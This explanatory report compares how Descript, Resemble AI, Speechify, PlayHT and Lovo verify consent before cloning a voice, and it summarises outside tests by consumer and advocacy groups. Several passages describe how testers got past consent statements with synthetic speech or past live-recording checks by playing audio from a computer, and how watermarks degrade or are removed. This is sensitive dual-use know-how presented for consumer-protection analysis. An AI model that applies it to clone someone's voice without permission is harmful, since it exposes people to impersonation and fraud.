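# How Descript, Resemble AI, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo check consent to voice cloning

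## What a consent check has to establish, and how outsiders have tested them

Voice cloning means making a computer model that speaks any typed text in a particular person's voice. The model is called a voice clone, the recording it is made from is the voice sample, and the person whose voice it copies is the speaker. Descript, Resemble AI, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo have all offered cloning to the public, free or for a few dollars, and each had to decide how to find out whether the speaker agreed. Descript has someone read a statement aloud, Resemble AI asks for a recording made on the spot and also adds watermarks, and the other three accepted the customer's word.

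Developers train a cloning program to turn text into speech using recordings of many people before it receives the voice sample. The sample supplies the individual voice. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists tone, pitch and cadence among the features that such programs analyse. The program then applies those features to whatever the user types, including sentences the speaker never said. A few seconds of audio is enough, according to a 2025 NBC News story republished by NBC Miami, and a TikTok or YouTube video can provide it.

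The speaker doesn't need to be present for any of this process. The user may be cloning their own voice to fix a podcast, but may also be a publisher cloning a hired narrator's voice or a film studio cloning an actor's. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at the nonprofit Consumer Reports, listed editing, dubbing and narration among the legitimate uses of voice cloning (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). He also quoted people who had answered the phone and heard what sounded like a grandchild asking for money. One of them, in New York, went to the bank for $5,000 and did not believe the teller who said it was a scam. Such scams are older than voice cloning, so some of the callers may have been people imitating the grandchild.

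Suppose a man finds a clip of his aunt speaking at a town meeting, which the council has posted online. The clip would produce the same clone whether he wanted her voice for a family film, with her permission, or to call her brother and ask for $5,000 while pretending to be her.

### Four questions and five kinds of check

A company considering the nephew's request could ask whether the aunt is present, whether she has agreed, what use she has agreed to, and who the nephew is. Answering one of these questions seldom answers the others. The aunt could be chatting near his laptop without knowing that it is recording her. She could have agreed by letter last week but not be present now. She could have agreed to the film without expecting her voice to be used in a phone call. And the company could have the nephew's name and card number on file and still know nothing about her.

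The simplest check is self-attestation, in which the user declares, usually by ticking a box, that he has the right to clone the voice, and the company does not verify it. The nephew can tick the box without his aunt's knowledge, so the company has no evidence on any of the four points. It can use his declaration against him later, but only if it can find him.

A company that uses a consent statement requires the speaker to read a set text of agreement aloud, and checks the recording before it makes the clone. Software can transcribe the recording and confirm that the words match. The council's clip is now useless by itself, because the aunt did not say those words at the meeting. The company must also make the clone from the statement itself or compare the two voices, because otherwise the nephew could read the text in his own voice. If the voice is really hers, the company has good evidence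 that she was there and that she agreed. It knows what use she agreed to only as far as the text specifies it, and a sentence consenting to "a clone" covers both the film and the phone call. But matching words do not prove that a living person spoke them, because a nephew who has already cloned his aunt's voice on a less careful service can have that clone read the statement.

A company that requires a live recording accepts a voice sample only through the microphone during the session and refuses uploaded files. This is weak evidence that the speaker is present, because a man trying to clone his aunt's voice could play a clip of her from his phone into the microphone. Even if she is there, a recording of her talking about the weather doesn't show that she agreed to have her voice cloned.

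An identity check ties the account to a real person, by means of a payment card, say, or an identity document. It tells the company who the nephew is, and leaves it as ignorant of the aunt as before. Its value comes afterwards, when the brother reports the call and the company has a name to give the police. (Knowing that his name is on file may also put the nephew off.)

A watermark, an inaudible signal that the company places in generated audio so that software can later recognise its source, also helps only after the fact. By the time anyone looks for it, the call to the brother is over. An investigator who finds the watermark learns which company's software produced the voice, but needs the company's account records to trace it to the nephew, and without an identity check those records may lead no further than a throwaway email address. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association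 of Voice Actors, wanted uploaded audio marked as well. In Proof News' 2024 investigation, *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, Friedlander argued that every uploaded file should be checked for whose voice it holds and whether that person authorised the upload. Such a check would stop the nephew before he had a clone, but it would need cooperation well beyond any single cloning company.

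### The five firms today

Descript makes an audio and video editor that includes voice cloning. Resemble AI sells synthetic speech, largely to developers. The latest evidence that it is in the cloning market is weak. Le Fil IA's *Meilleures API de clonage vocal en 2026* (2026) included it in a September comparison of seven services, but the site's AI agents wrote and published that article without human review. Speechify, best known for an app that reads documents aloud, still offers cloning, and the Consumer Federation of America (2026) publicised a complaint to regulators about it in July. Lovo, of Berkeley, California, sells a speech generator named Genny.

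PlayHT no longer exists; Meta bought the company, by then called PlayAI, in July 2025. Bloomberg's *Meta acquires voice AI startup PlayAI, continuing to add talent* (2025) reported on 12 July that the deal was complete, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it. The price is not public. *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices* (Shibu, 2025) reported that 35 staff moved to Meta.

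PlayHT shut down in stages. The Kore.ai Contact Center Team (2025), in *PlayHT TTS Support Discontinued*, told customers to change speech supplier before 15 July. By 30 July, Coyle (2025), in *PlayHT deprecation notice*, was telling users of the audio company AudioStack that PlayHT's voices no longer worked. PlayHT's remaining services reportedly ended on 31 December 2025. The sale and the loss of PlayHT's voices to business customers that summer are certain, but this final date is slightly less so because the evidence is less direct. Part of the evidence comes from Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models. A user on Groq's forum wrote that all PlayAI services would shut down that day, and Groq's *Model Deprecation* lists the same date for the two PlayAI speech models it hosted, though it gives the arrival of better models as the reason.

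### Three tests of several firms at once

Three organisations have tried the products of several cloning companies side by side. All three included ElevenLabs, a larger competitor.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against hate and disinformation online, tested six voice-cloning tools in May 2024, as elections approached in the United States, Britain and the European Union. It chose the publicly available tools with the most web traffic: Descript, ElevenLabs, Invideo AI, PlayHT, Speechify and Veed. Its researchers picked eight politicians, among them Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Keir Starmer and Emmanuel Macron, and took a voice sample of about two minutes from one public video of each. They then tried to make every tool produce five false statements in every voice, for a total of 240 runs. The statements included an admission of misusing campaign funds and a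 warning to stay at home because of bomb threats at polling stations. A run counted as a safety failure if at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people, and 193 runs, or 80 per cent, were failures by that standard. Of the other 47 runs, the tools blocked 25 and produced unconvincing audio in 22.

The 80 per cent figure needs care as a measure of consent checks. The test tried eight voices on each tool, making 48 pairings of a tool with a speaker who had not agreed, while the five statements tested whether the company would object to the words. All 25 blocked clips came from ElevenLabs, which blocked the voices of certain well-known politicians whoever was asking, a safeguard that does not protect private individuals.

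Three of the six tools required a set statement as the voice sample. The researchers got past this by using a different cloning tool to generate the statement in the target's voice. Those three tools produced 21 of the 22 unconvincing clips, so the requirement seems to have lowered the quality of the clones even where it failed to prevent them. A further limitation is that the researchers themselves judged whether their clips could mislead.

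In June 2024, the US investigative outlet Proof News published a survey of eight tools: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo, Veed, VoCloner, Descript and Respeecher. The reporters tried to clone an identifiable person's voice with each. They noted any technical hurdles that might stop an average user, and the declarations and terms of service they were shown, but did not score the tools. Proof News concluded that most of the companies had no real barrier to this kind of cloning, and that only Respeecher, which sells to film and games studios and requires a signed agreement, seemed to verify permission. The reporters acknowledged that they had not covered every tool or every kind of misuse. They also used mostly free accounts, and tested the $5-a-month version of ElevenLabs when the $99 version had an extra voice check, so the survey describes what a casual user encountered.

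Both tests cover the products as of spring 2024, and a company may have tightened or dropped its check since then.

The third test is more recent, though also more than a year and a half old, and is the only one to include all five firms, along with ElevenLabs. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* announced the results in March 2025. According to Brookman, the researchers chose companies whose tools were free or cheap and whose safeguards varied, then tried to clone one Consumer Reports employee's voice from audio that was already public, which is close to the nephew's situation. They succeeded easily with four of the six products. Four products, though not all the same ones, asked new customers for only a name, an email address or both before letting them make clones.

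The researchers also read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions. Gradient Flow notes that not all of the companies replied, and the answers from those that did were self-reported. The researchers tested one voice on six hand-picked products, so the result shows what was possible on those services that winter and can't be used to estimate how often cloning without consent succeeds across the market.

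### Why the counts differ

Consumer Reports wrote that four of the six companies, all but Descript and Resemble AI, failed to take basic steps. NBC News covered the same test and wrote that five of the six had safeguards that were easy to bypass. Both counts are right, because a company can take basic steps and still have safeguards that are easy to bypass.

Consumer Reports sorted the companies by whether they had put any technical obstacle in the user's way, and four had only self-attestation. NBC sorted them by how hard the obstacle was to get around. NBC Miami reports that the researchers defeated Resemble AI's live recording requirement by playing a recording from a computer, so NBC grouped Resemble AI with those four. It left Descript out of the group because faking Descript's consent statement required a clone from another service. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack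 proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) adds that the resulting Resemble AI clone was not "compelling". A year earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had not counted unconvincing clips as safety failures, and Resemble AI might have passed under that rule. A stricter reader could fail all six companies, since a determined user could get around every check.

Consumer Reports gave credit for imperfect checks because "imperfect safeguards are better than none", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it’s me*. That seems fair up to a point. A nephew acting on impulse, with one clip and ten minutes, may well give up at a check that a practised fraudster would get round. But how much the consent statement protects the aunt depends on other companies. If even one service will clone her voice from the council's clip, he can use that clone to read the statement that another service requires.

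### The minimum that Consumer Reports proposed

The central demand was a technical means of confirming the speaker's consent, such as, in Brookman's example, a recording of a unique script. The script needs to be unique because a recording of a fixed text can be kept and reused. Companies should also collect payment card details as well as a name and email address, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer. They should watermark the audio their software generates and offer the public a tool that recognises it.

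Other recommendations are that companies should block unauthorized clones of celebrities and political figures, and that their software should refuse to generate sexual content or phrases common in scams. Companies should also consider supervising cloning themselves instead of offering do-it-yourself products, and might limit access to finished clones and settle by contract who is liable for their misuse.

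In the nephew's case, the unique script would require him to get his aunt to read it or to supply a good imitation of her voice, and the card would put his name on file. A filter might catch the plea for $5,000, but it would be enforcing the company's idea of harm. Apart from the supervised arrangement, nothing on the list has the company ask the aunt whether she meant to allow the film, the phone call or both.

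The list has no legal force, but Consumer Reports argued that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. According to Gradient Flow, Consumer Reports also asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to use its existing power over unfair practices against these products.

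## Descript: a spoken consent statement

Descript already makes the speaker read a script aloud, as Consumer Reports recommended, but every speaker reads the same script. Descript's software transcribes a recording, and the user edits the audio by editing the transcript. With a voice clone, the user can also type in a correction that was never recorded, and the clone speaks it.

### From statement to clone

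After the user labels a speaker in the transcript and asks for a clone, the program displays the consent statement. The speaker reads it into the microphone, listens back, and can record it again before submitting it. Descript also accepts an uploaded recording of the statement, for users who are cloning someone else's voice or whose speaker can't record in the program. The statement must be in English even if the clone will speak Spanish. According to Descript's *Create a custom voice clone*, the clone is typically ready within minutes.

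The statement is 63 words long and takes less than half a minute to read. It opens with "I want Descript to create an artificial version of my voice", and the speaker then says that they can use this voice and are training it by reading aloud. The second half describes the Earth, with its mountains, oceans and cities, presumably to give the software a wider range of sounds.

Proof News found in 2024 that Descript's software transcribes the recording to check that the words match. Descript makes the clone from that same recording. So the nephew can't use the council's clip, and reading the statement himself would only clone his own voice. He also can't submit a valid statement and add the clip later, because Descript doesn't accept more voice samples once the clone exists.

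Descript used to ask for at least ten minutes of speech. It now asks for less, which lowers the quality of the clone, and some customers want the longer training back. In a thread on the company's feedback board, *Bring back classic Overdub / Allow more training for AI Voice*, one customer wrote of the older clone, "It sounded just like me", and complained that the new one did not.

### What the speaker agrees to

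Two earlier versions of the statement survive from when Descript called its cloning feature Overdub and collected the longer voice sample separately. In one, speakers gave their name, said that they were "currently speaking" and asked for a clone. They also acknowledged that the clone could produce speech in their voice, without mentioning who would produce that speech.

In the other version, Descript had the speaker claim to own the voice "you are listening to right now" and consent to a clone based on the recordings in one project. The speaker gave no name, but she acknowledged that the account owner, and anyone the owner shared access with, would be able to generate speech in her voice.

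A name gives an investigator something to check, although a speaker can give a false one. The phrase "currently speaking" offers less assurance than it seems to, since a recording of it would sound the same a year later. The acknowledgement about the account owner would have helped the aunt most, because it told her that someone else might type the words for her cloned voice.

The current statement has none of these. By its literal wording, the aunt authorises a clone only for her own use, which is an odd thing to record if the nephew is going to operate it. None of the three versions includes a purpose or end date, so none distinguishes using the clone in the film from using it in the phone call.

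Descript's ethics statement says that "you should own and control the use of your digital voice", and that its verbal check ensures customers can make only clones that the voice's owner has authorised. Descript could keep the promise of control more easily when customers could clone only their own voices, a rule stated on its site in *This text to speech software will change the way you edit audio* (Zaldúa, 2020). Descript's founder, Andrew Mason, repeated the rule in *Thoughts on cloning voices of the deceased*, after a documentary used a clone of the late Anthony Bourdain's voice. "Unapproved voice cloning is a slippery slope", he wrote, arguing that a company that starts judging which cases are ethical will end up allowing anything. Descript still refuses to clone the dead, but it now lets a customer hold a clone of another living person's voice, and the account holder then controls that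 clone.

### Who answers for a false statement

Descript's *Terms of Service* (2025) add a self-attestation to the spoken check and make the user responsible for permission. Under clause 9.3, a user who submits a statement or other training audio warrants that every speaker has consented, and promises not to submit a deceptive statement or imitate another person. Clause 8.1(h) bans attempts to clone a speaker who has not consented. If someone makes a claim against Descript over the recording, clause 13 requires the user to cover the company's losses, including lawyers' fees.

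This gives the aunt little protection. The contract is between Descript and the nephew and expressly gives third parties no rights, so she can't enforce the ban on cloning her. She may have a claim under privacy or publicity law. If she complains, Descript can delete the clone, but it decides whether to do so.

Clause 9.3 also lets customers train a clone "in some cases" on other recordings of a consenting speaker. The current help pages don't offer this option, and if Descript opened it to everyone, the procedure would lose its main strength.

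### What the testers found

In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Proof News both used synthetic speech from another service to pass Descript's consent check. Descript blocked none of the Center's 40 runs, producing 34 convincing clips and 6 unconvincing ones.

Speechify and PlayHT, which had no such check, produced 40 convincing clips out of 40. The consent statement may explain part of the difference, but the quality of the cloning software probably mattered too, because Invideo AI and Veed also required a statement and their results varied widely, with 2 and 13 unconvincing clips respectively. Each politician's voice was used for five clips, so one or two poor clones may account for Descript's six unconvincing clips.

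Proof News also noted that Descript's free account limited generated speech to about a thousand different words and replaced the rest with gibberish. This would hamper a casual impostor until he paid for a subscription.

Press accounts of the 2025 test disagree about how easily Descript's consent statement can be bypassed. IT Brew reported that, according to Consumer Reports, it could "easily be bypassed" with a clone from a different tool, while NBC Miami called it "somewhat effective". Neither outlet reported that the researchers had actually bypassed it.

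In Consumer Reports' account to the Senate, Brookman credited Descript with making misuse harder by requiring a specific phrase. Descript was evidently not among the four products the researchers found easy to misuse, so the 2025 test identified the loophole, but the demonstrations of it date from 2024. Brookman also listed Descript among the companies that required only a name, an email address or both to open an account.

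Descript did not respond to Proof News. When the Center published its results, *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (Huo, 2024) reported that the company had not responded to NPR either. No later response is known, but two of the company's documents are relevant to the problem. The help pages now list "Audio from an AI or artificial source" among the things that Descript cannot clone. This could mean that a filter catches synthetic speech or that a rule forbids submitting it. A rule seems more likely, because a warning about breaching the terms follows.

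Descript's *Privacy Policy* (2025) describes a technical measure to authenticate users and prevent fraud. Descript makes voiceprints, sets of measurements that software uses to recognise a voice, from the consent statement and from the recording that the user is editing. This might expose a user whose statement and project contain different voices. It looks less useful against a good clone, which imitates the features that a voiceprint measures. Descript hasn't published results for either measure, so the 2024 tests remain the best evidence on synthetic statements.

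### Whether a forger gains anything

Veed, a video-editing company whose similar check failed in the same way, did reply to Proof News. Its co-founder Sabba Keynejad called the test "an unrealistic use case". He argued that anyone able to fake the statement already has a clone and has no reason to make another on a service that requires registration and user verification.

That is right for the nephew's phone call. He can ask for $5,000 with his first clone, and making a second one with Descript would take time and might lower the quality. The failure of Descript's check therefore adds little to the danger his aunt is already in.

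The argument is weaker if the first clone is of limited use. In 2024, for instance, Speechify's free version generated at most 1,000 characters at a time. Someone who wanted to alter a genuine recording of the aunt would also have a reason to want her clone inside an audio editor. They would gain a consent recording too, which might make the clone look authorised to anyone who asked. Keynejad also relied partly on user verification, which Descript's name-or-email sign-up hardly provides.

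Callum Hood, the Center's head of research, told NPR that vulnerability in some of the tools "makes all of them more vulnerable". He and Keynejad can both be right, since Keynejad was asking how much extra harm a second clone does, while Hood was asking whether the second company's check can be trusted. Descript claims that its check ensures authorisation, so Hood's point counts against that claim even where the extra harm is small. Descript seems aware that its check depends on other companies' tools, since it says in its ethics statement that it hopes competitors will adopt similar constraints.

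In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America reported that Speechify, a competitor of Descript, displayed a script but accepted a recording of entirely different words. Easy first clones were still available after PlayHT closed.

### A new sentence for each speaker

*Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes an alternative to Descript's fixed text. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, published it as a demonstration with code for others to copy. In each session, a language model writes two new sentences for the speaker to read. The first gives consent and names the cloning model. The second adds variety of sound and can be about something like the weather or a coffee shop. Speech recognition software compares the recording with the text, and if they match, the system makes the clone from that recording. Hugging Face recommends accepting speech only from the microphone.

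The two designs have a good deal in common, including the filler about nothing in particular, but they differ in whether an old recording could be reused. If the aunt had once read Descript's statement for the film and emailed the file to her nephew, that file could be used to make a second clone on another account without her knowledge, because the statement's wording hasn't changed. Under Hugging Face's design the file would be useless, because the next session would ask for different sentences.

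Newly written consent sentences give almost no protection against synthetic speech, because a voice clone can read a new sentence as easily as an old one. They would not have stopped the 2024 testers. Hugging Face concedes that its design is "not foolproof" for this reason, and suggests that later versions might compare voices or examine where the audio came from.

Descript began with something close to this design. When it launched Overdub in 2019, it said speakers had to record randomly generated sentences, so that nobody could train a clone on existing recordings. It hasn't explained why it moved to a fixed text. Convenience is a plausible reason, since a customer can email a fixed text to a narrator and get the recording back later.

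### When the speaker is somewhere else

Customers wanted to work that way before Descript made it easy. In *Remote Overdubbing*, a request on Descript's feedback board, one team said it had tried to clone the voices of two distant clients, who had sent training audio and recorded consent, but the older system never produced the clones. The team had to give the clients temporary access to its account and teach them to record there. This was tedious, but it let the speakers see the account their voices were going into.

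The client can now send a single file containing both the speaker's voice and her statement of consent. Descript's published procedure doesn't include contacting the speaker to ask whether she knows who will use the clone. Descript requires the user to be acting on the speaker's behalf, with her recorded authorisation. A nephew who uses his aunt's cloned voice in his own film is acting on his own behalf, even if she is happy to help.

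Under the same rule, Descript won't clone the voice of someone who consents but can't record the statement. It would turn down a man who has lost his speech even if he had hours of old recordings and gave written permission.

### When the speaker changes her mind

Suppose the aunt agrees to the film, sends her statement and regrets it a month later. She can't delete the cloned voice herself because the account is her nephew's, so she has to persuade him to do it or write to Descript.

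The privacy policy gives residents of certain US states deletion rights, and Europeans can ask for erasure, subject to some limits. To verify a US request, Descript may ask for an email address or details of recent dealings with the company, but the aunt may never have dealt with it. Descript may also have copied her training audio into its research data after removing the link to the nephew's account, which could make the audio hard to find.

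The terms also give Descript a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use the nephew's uploads to provide and improve its service. A legal right to deletion may override that licence, depending on where she lives. Even if Descript deleted everything, the nephew would still have any audio he had already exported.

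## Resemble AI: live recording and watermarks

Resemble AI no longer sells voice clones to new customers. Its chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed, announced the change on 13 August in *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection* (2026). The company now focuses on software that detects synthetic audio, images and video, so the September comparison that listed it among cloning services was out of date. The company still supports existing customers, and anyone can still download its free cloning models.

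### What the company required

As described, Resemble AI's check was at least as strict as Descript's. In *Introducing Neural Speech AI Watermarker* (2023), the company described a "consent clip", which the customer had to supply in the voice they wanted to clone. Software compared the clip with the other voice samples and blocked the clone if the voices didn't match. A nephew who uploaded the council's recording of his aunt and recorded the consent clip himself would have failed the check.

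The company admitted that someone might fake the clip, but argued that such a person "must already have access to deep-faking tools". Veed's co-founder made a similar argument a year later. Even so, Resemble AI decided that the clip alone was no longer enough and added its watermark as a second safeguard.

Ahmed repeated the rule to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2024. In *Written Testimony of Zohaib Ahmed, CEO and Founder of Resemble AI*, he added that customers had to record particular sentences, and that companies buying custom work went through a separate process to show that their voice actors had consented. That September, he again ruled out voice cloning without permission in *Our Commitment to Consent* (2024).

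In November 2025, Resemble AI still promised on its ethics page that it cloned voices only with the speaker's "explicit consent", and said that users recited "a unique set of sentences". If the sentences changed each time, that was an advantage over Descript's fixed text. The company didn't explain what "unique" meant or publish the sentences, so it is unclear whether the aunt would have been agreeing to the film, the phone call or anything at all.

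None of these documents sets separate rules for quick clones, professional clones or clones made through the API. *Understanding the Importance of Consent for Voice Cloning*, a help page online in January 2026, requires consent from people "contributing their voice data" but doesn't specify what form the consent must take.

By December 2026, Resemble AI had rewritten its ethics page to focus on detection. The page now describes the consent rule in the past tense, as something the company required before creating "any clone". The new list of banned uses includes enrolling someone's voice in the company's recognition service without consent. It omits impersonation and unsolicited phone calls, which the old list banned, although contracts with the remaining cloning customers may still ban them.

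### A recording played from a computer

Consumer Reports encountered a different check when it tested Resemble AI in 2025. The company required a live recording, and the researchers passed the check by playing audio of their colleague from a computer. According to IT Brew, the rule applied to a customer's first clone, which suggests that later clones could be made from uploaded files.

The researchers used audio that was already public, which is very unlikely to have contained Resemble AI's special sentences, so the software evidently didn't require them, at least for the product tested. Neither IT Brew nor NBC News mentioned a consent clip. Perhaps the company required the clip only for larger clones built from uploaded samples and treated a live recording as sufficient for a quick one. That would explain the result, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about "any clone".

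In this test, the live recording established only that sound was reaching the microphone, although it is meant to show that someone is speaking at that moment. It also didn't establish whether the speaker had agreed. The nephew could have passed by playing the council's clip through a loudspeaker. His clone might have been unconvincing, as the researchers' was, but one clone of one voice is too little to show that the method usually fails.

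Resemble AI charged $1 to make a custom clone, NBC Miami reports. If the customer paid by card, the company would have had the cardholder's name, which is more than Descript's sign-up provided.

An unnamed Resemble AI spokesperson told NBC News by email that the company had "implemented robust safeguards to prevent the creation of deepfakes". The full sentence appeared word for word on the company's ethics page that November. The quoted reply does not address the recording played from a computer, and no fuller answer is known.

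### The offer to PlayHT's customers

When PlayHT was closing after its sale to Meta, Resemble AI tried to recruit PlayHT's customers. In *Migrate from Play.ai to Resemble and get first month free*, the company promised to re-clone their voices within 24 hours, with "no hoops", and to give them a free month of a $99 plan. Customers opened a free account, uploaded or recorded a voice sample, and emailed a screenshot or invoice as proof of their PlayHT subscription.

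The advertised procedure has no step for showing the speaker's consent. Resemble AI may have asked for a consent clip after the customer logged in, as its policy required. But an invoice from PlayHT shows only that the customer paid. PlayHT had taken the customer's word about consent, so a customer who ticked its box without asking the speaker could also have produced an invoice.

A publisher with a narrator's consent to a PlayHT clone did not necessarily have her consent to let a second company hold her voice. Customers who took the offer could also upload samples, so the live recording rule either no longer applied or did not extend to them.

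### How PerTh hides a signal

Resemble AI's watermark is named PerTh, from "perceptual" and "threshold". It relies on auditory masking, in which a loud sound keeps people from hearing quieter sounds close to it in time and frequency. For example, a cymbal crash will cover a faint hiss.

After the speech software generates a sentence, PerTh adds faint sounds where the voice will cover them. Resemble AI's *PerTh Watermarker* explains that these sounds use the frequencies most common in speech, so removing them tends to damage the voice too. A decoder checks recordings for the pattern. During training, the company added noise to the marked audio and stretched or shifted it before the decoder received it, so the system would learn to use patterns that survive these changes. The signal runs through the whole recording, and any fragment that isn't silent should be enough to detect it.

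Anyone can read the original version of the watermark because Resemble AI provides the decoder for free. The company's *Chatterbox TTS* includes a short script that returns 1 if the watermark is present and 0 if it is not. The aunt's brother could check a recording of the call himself if he were comfortable running a few lines of code.

The company claims that the decoder recovers the signal almost 100 per cent of the time after changes in speed, added noise and re-encoding, including MP3 compression. In *Chatterbox Multilingual v3* (2026), Zihan Jin, a company engineer, added telephone compression and partial clipping to this list, but acknowledged that Resemble AI had not yet published systematic tests of how well the watermark resists deliberate removal.

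### How well the signal survives

In *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement*, outside researchers Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested PerTh and five other watermarks on 200 clips of people reading audiobooks. They aimed for a detector setting that would wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked clips.

Each of the six watermarks had a detection rate of at least 99.5 per cent on unaltered audio. PerTh's rate fell to 86.5 per cent when the researchers added noise with a hundredth of the speech's power. It fell to 60 per cent when they passed the clips through a neural codec, which compresses sound and rebuilds it with a neural network. A different program that rebuilt the speech left the rate at 100 per cent.

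These figures are worse than "nearly 100 per cent", but they don't directly contradict the company's claim, because it hasn't specified how loud its test noise was and Zhong and colleagues didn't report a result for MP3. Deliberate removal was a more serious problem, with some of their attacks cutting PerTh's detection rate to 4 per cent or less. Resemble AI accepts that no watermark is "unconditionally unremovable".

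Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, had already tested nine other watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion and found that none withstood them all. The distortions included playing the audio aloud and re-recording it, which none of the watermarks' developers had claimed theirs would survive. The nephew's call might pass through a loudspeaker, a microphone and the phone network before reaching the brother's voicemail, and neither study measured PerTh over that route.

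### One mark for the film and the phone call

Suppose the aunt agrees to the film, and her nephew makes the narration with a watermarked clone. He then uses the same clone to leave her brother a voicemail asking for $5,000. The decoder returns 1 for the saved message, meaning it detected the watermark.

That result is good evidence that a machine produced the voice. It may clear the aunt of making the call, and the police can learn from it whose software to ask about. But the decoder also returns 1 for the film's narration, which she did allow, and it would return 1 for both even if she had never agreed to anything.

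Ahmed claimed more for watermarking in his Senate testimony, where he argued that it would let voters distinguish between "voices created with consent and unauthorized deepfakes". That would work only if nobody could get a watermarked clone without the speaker's consent, so the watermark is no better as evidence of consent than Resemble's earlier consent check, which Consumer Reports got past with a recording.

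The watermark may also be of little help in finding the nephew. Resemble AI told NIST, the US standards agency, in written comments that its watermarking linked voices to "their originators" and prevented anonymity. But according to Jin, the watermark in the company's free models is a yes-or-no signal that doesn't identify the customer or the version of the model. The paid service may have stored more, since Ahmed told the Senate that PerTh embedded "packets of data".

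A newer version, Resemble AI's *PerTh Multimodal Watermarker*, can carry a label in a custom message of 16 to 256 bits. Even 16 bits allow 65,536 labels, enough for many businesses to give every customer a number. But this version is for enterprise customers, and a business would have to choose to use it to number customers.

### Chatterbox on the nephew's own computer

Chatterbox is a family of speech models that Resemble AI released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them for free. Users run a model on their own machines and give it a voice sample. A few seconds of audio is enough to "clone any voice", according to Resemble AI's *New Chatterbox Turbo*.

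No consent check remains in the published instructions, which include no consent statement, live recording, identity check or even a box to tick. The nephew can use the council's clip as it is. The closest thing to a safeguard for the aunt is a line in the disclaimer: "Don't use this model to do bad things."

In 2023 Resemble AI reasoned that anyone able to fake its consent clip must already have deepfake tools, but by 2025 it was offering such a tool for free.

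The free models add the PerTh watermark by default, which annoys some users. In *Watermark*, a Hugging Face discussion, the user eugenc33 compared it to carving your initials into the bread of a sandwich before giving it away. A Resemble AI employee replied that people who disliked the watermark didn't have to use the model, and that it would be a problem only for people committing fraud.

However, Resemble AI can't make everyone keep the watermark. The licence permits altered versions, and *chatterbox ONNX*, a repackaged copy on Hugging Face, lists watermarked output as optional. In June 2026 the company also released a version for business use through the chip maker NVIDIA, and customers who wanted the watermark had to ask Resemble AI for a separate key. A result of 0 therefore doesn't show that a recording is genuine, or even that it didn't come from Chatterbox.

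A result of 1 may not help the police identify who made the audio. They could ask Resemble AI for its customer records if the nephew used the hosted service. But if he ran Chatterbox on his laptop, the company has no record of what he generated, and the watermark only links the audio to a model anyone can download for free. Ahmed says the company's open models, which include the Chatterbox family, have been downloaded more than 17 million times.

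The mark could be more useful to other cloning companies. Because the decoder is free, Descript, for example, could run it on each consent statement and refuse any that returned 1. If the watermark survived, this would stop a nephew who had faked his aunt's statement with an unaltered copy of Chatterbox from getting a second clone from Descript, though he could still use the first.

A developer could also add a spoken consent step like Hugging Face's to Chatterbox, but someone running their own copy has no reason to install one. Resemble AI retired the models commercially in August 2026 and left the code online as an archive, without support or updates. Even if the company took the archive down, the copies people already have would keep working.

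## Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo: the user's own declaration

Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required users to declare that they had the right to clone the voice, which is slightly more than Chatterbox requires.

Ticking that box moves legal responsibility towards the user, but the company checks nothing. If the nephew's declaration is false, the company can close his account and tell anyone who complains that he lied, though his aunt may still have a claim against both him and the company. The box may still do some good, since users who had never thought about permission will read that they need it. It is unknown how many of them then stop.

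### What each company had users declare

Proof News found in June 2024 that Lovo had users confirm that they "possess the required rights or permissions" to copy the voice samples. Users also promised not to use the results for anything unlawful, deceitful or harmful. Lovo's terms were stricter and required the "written consent, release, and/or permission" of every identifiable person whose voice went into a clone, but Lovo didn't ask to see the document. It offered an optional form for the voice owner's contact details. If Lovo had required the form and written to the address given, the aunt might have heard about the clone, unless her nephew had entered another of his own addresses.

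PlayHT's users agreed that they had "all the necessary rights or consents to clone and use this voice". In its terms, the company disclaimed any obligation to control what users submitted.

PlayHT's box seems to conflict with Huo's report for NPR on 31 May 2024 that the company had no policies against misleading content or cloning without consent. PlayHT could have added the box between then and 6 June, the date of the Proof News screenshot, but more probably both reports were right. NPR was comparing companies' published rules, and a company can make users vouch for their rights without publishing a ban. Neither a ban nor a box requires the company to check anything, though a ban would give the aunt a rule to cite if she complained.

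According to the Consumer Federation of America, Speechify users tick a box declaring that they have the right to upload the voice, and they type in a name. They also affirm that the voice doesn't belong to a celebrity or political figure. They can invent the name and use a different one for each clone.

Speechify's terms forbid "deceptive or misleading voice clones without the explicit consent" of the person copied. Read literally, this doesn't cover a clone made without consent that deceives no one, such as the aunt's voice in a film whose credits identify it as synthetic. Speechify probably meant to ban both deceptive clones and clones made without consent, and NPR read its policies that way.

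### Testing the three services

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which got a convincing clip from Speechify and PlayHT in every run, did not test Lovo.

Proof News called PlayHT the most permissive of the tools it tried. Free users could keep one clone at a time, which PlayHT deleted after an hour. That was long enough for a phone call, and they could then make another clone. The free version also put few limits on what users could make a clone say, so it was especially useful for faking the statements that Descript and Veed required. Lovo gave free users lower-quality speech, which may have hindered impostors even if Lovo did it to sell subscriptions.

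Testers only had to tick a box to clone a voice with Speechify, PlayHT or Lovo. Consumer Reports easily made clones with all three in 2025, and with one other service. TechRadar also made one in PlayHT's phone app that March without starting the paid trial.

Speechify and PlayHT did not respond to NPR, and neither PlayHT nor Lovo responded to Proof News. Speechify also did not answer Consumer Reports' questions, according to the Federation.

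### The complaint against Speechify

On 27 July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) announced that it had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Students at UCLA Law School's Information Policy Lab prepared the complaint with the Federation.

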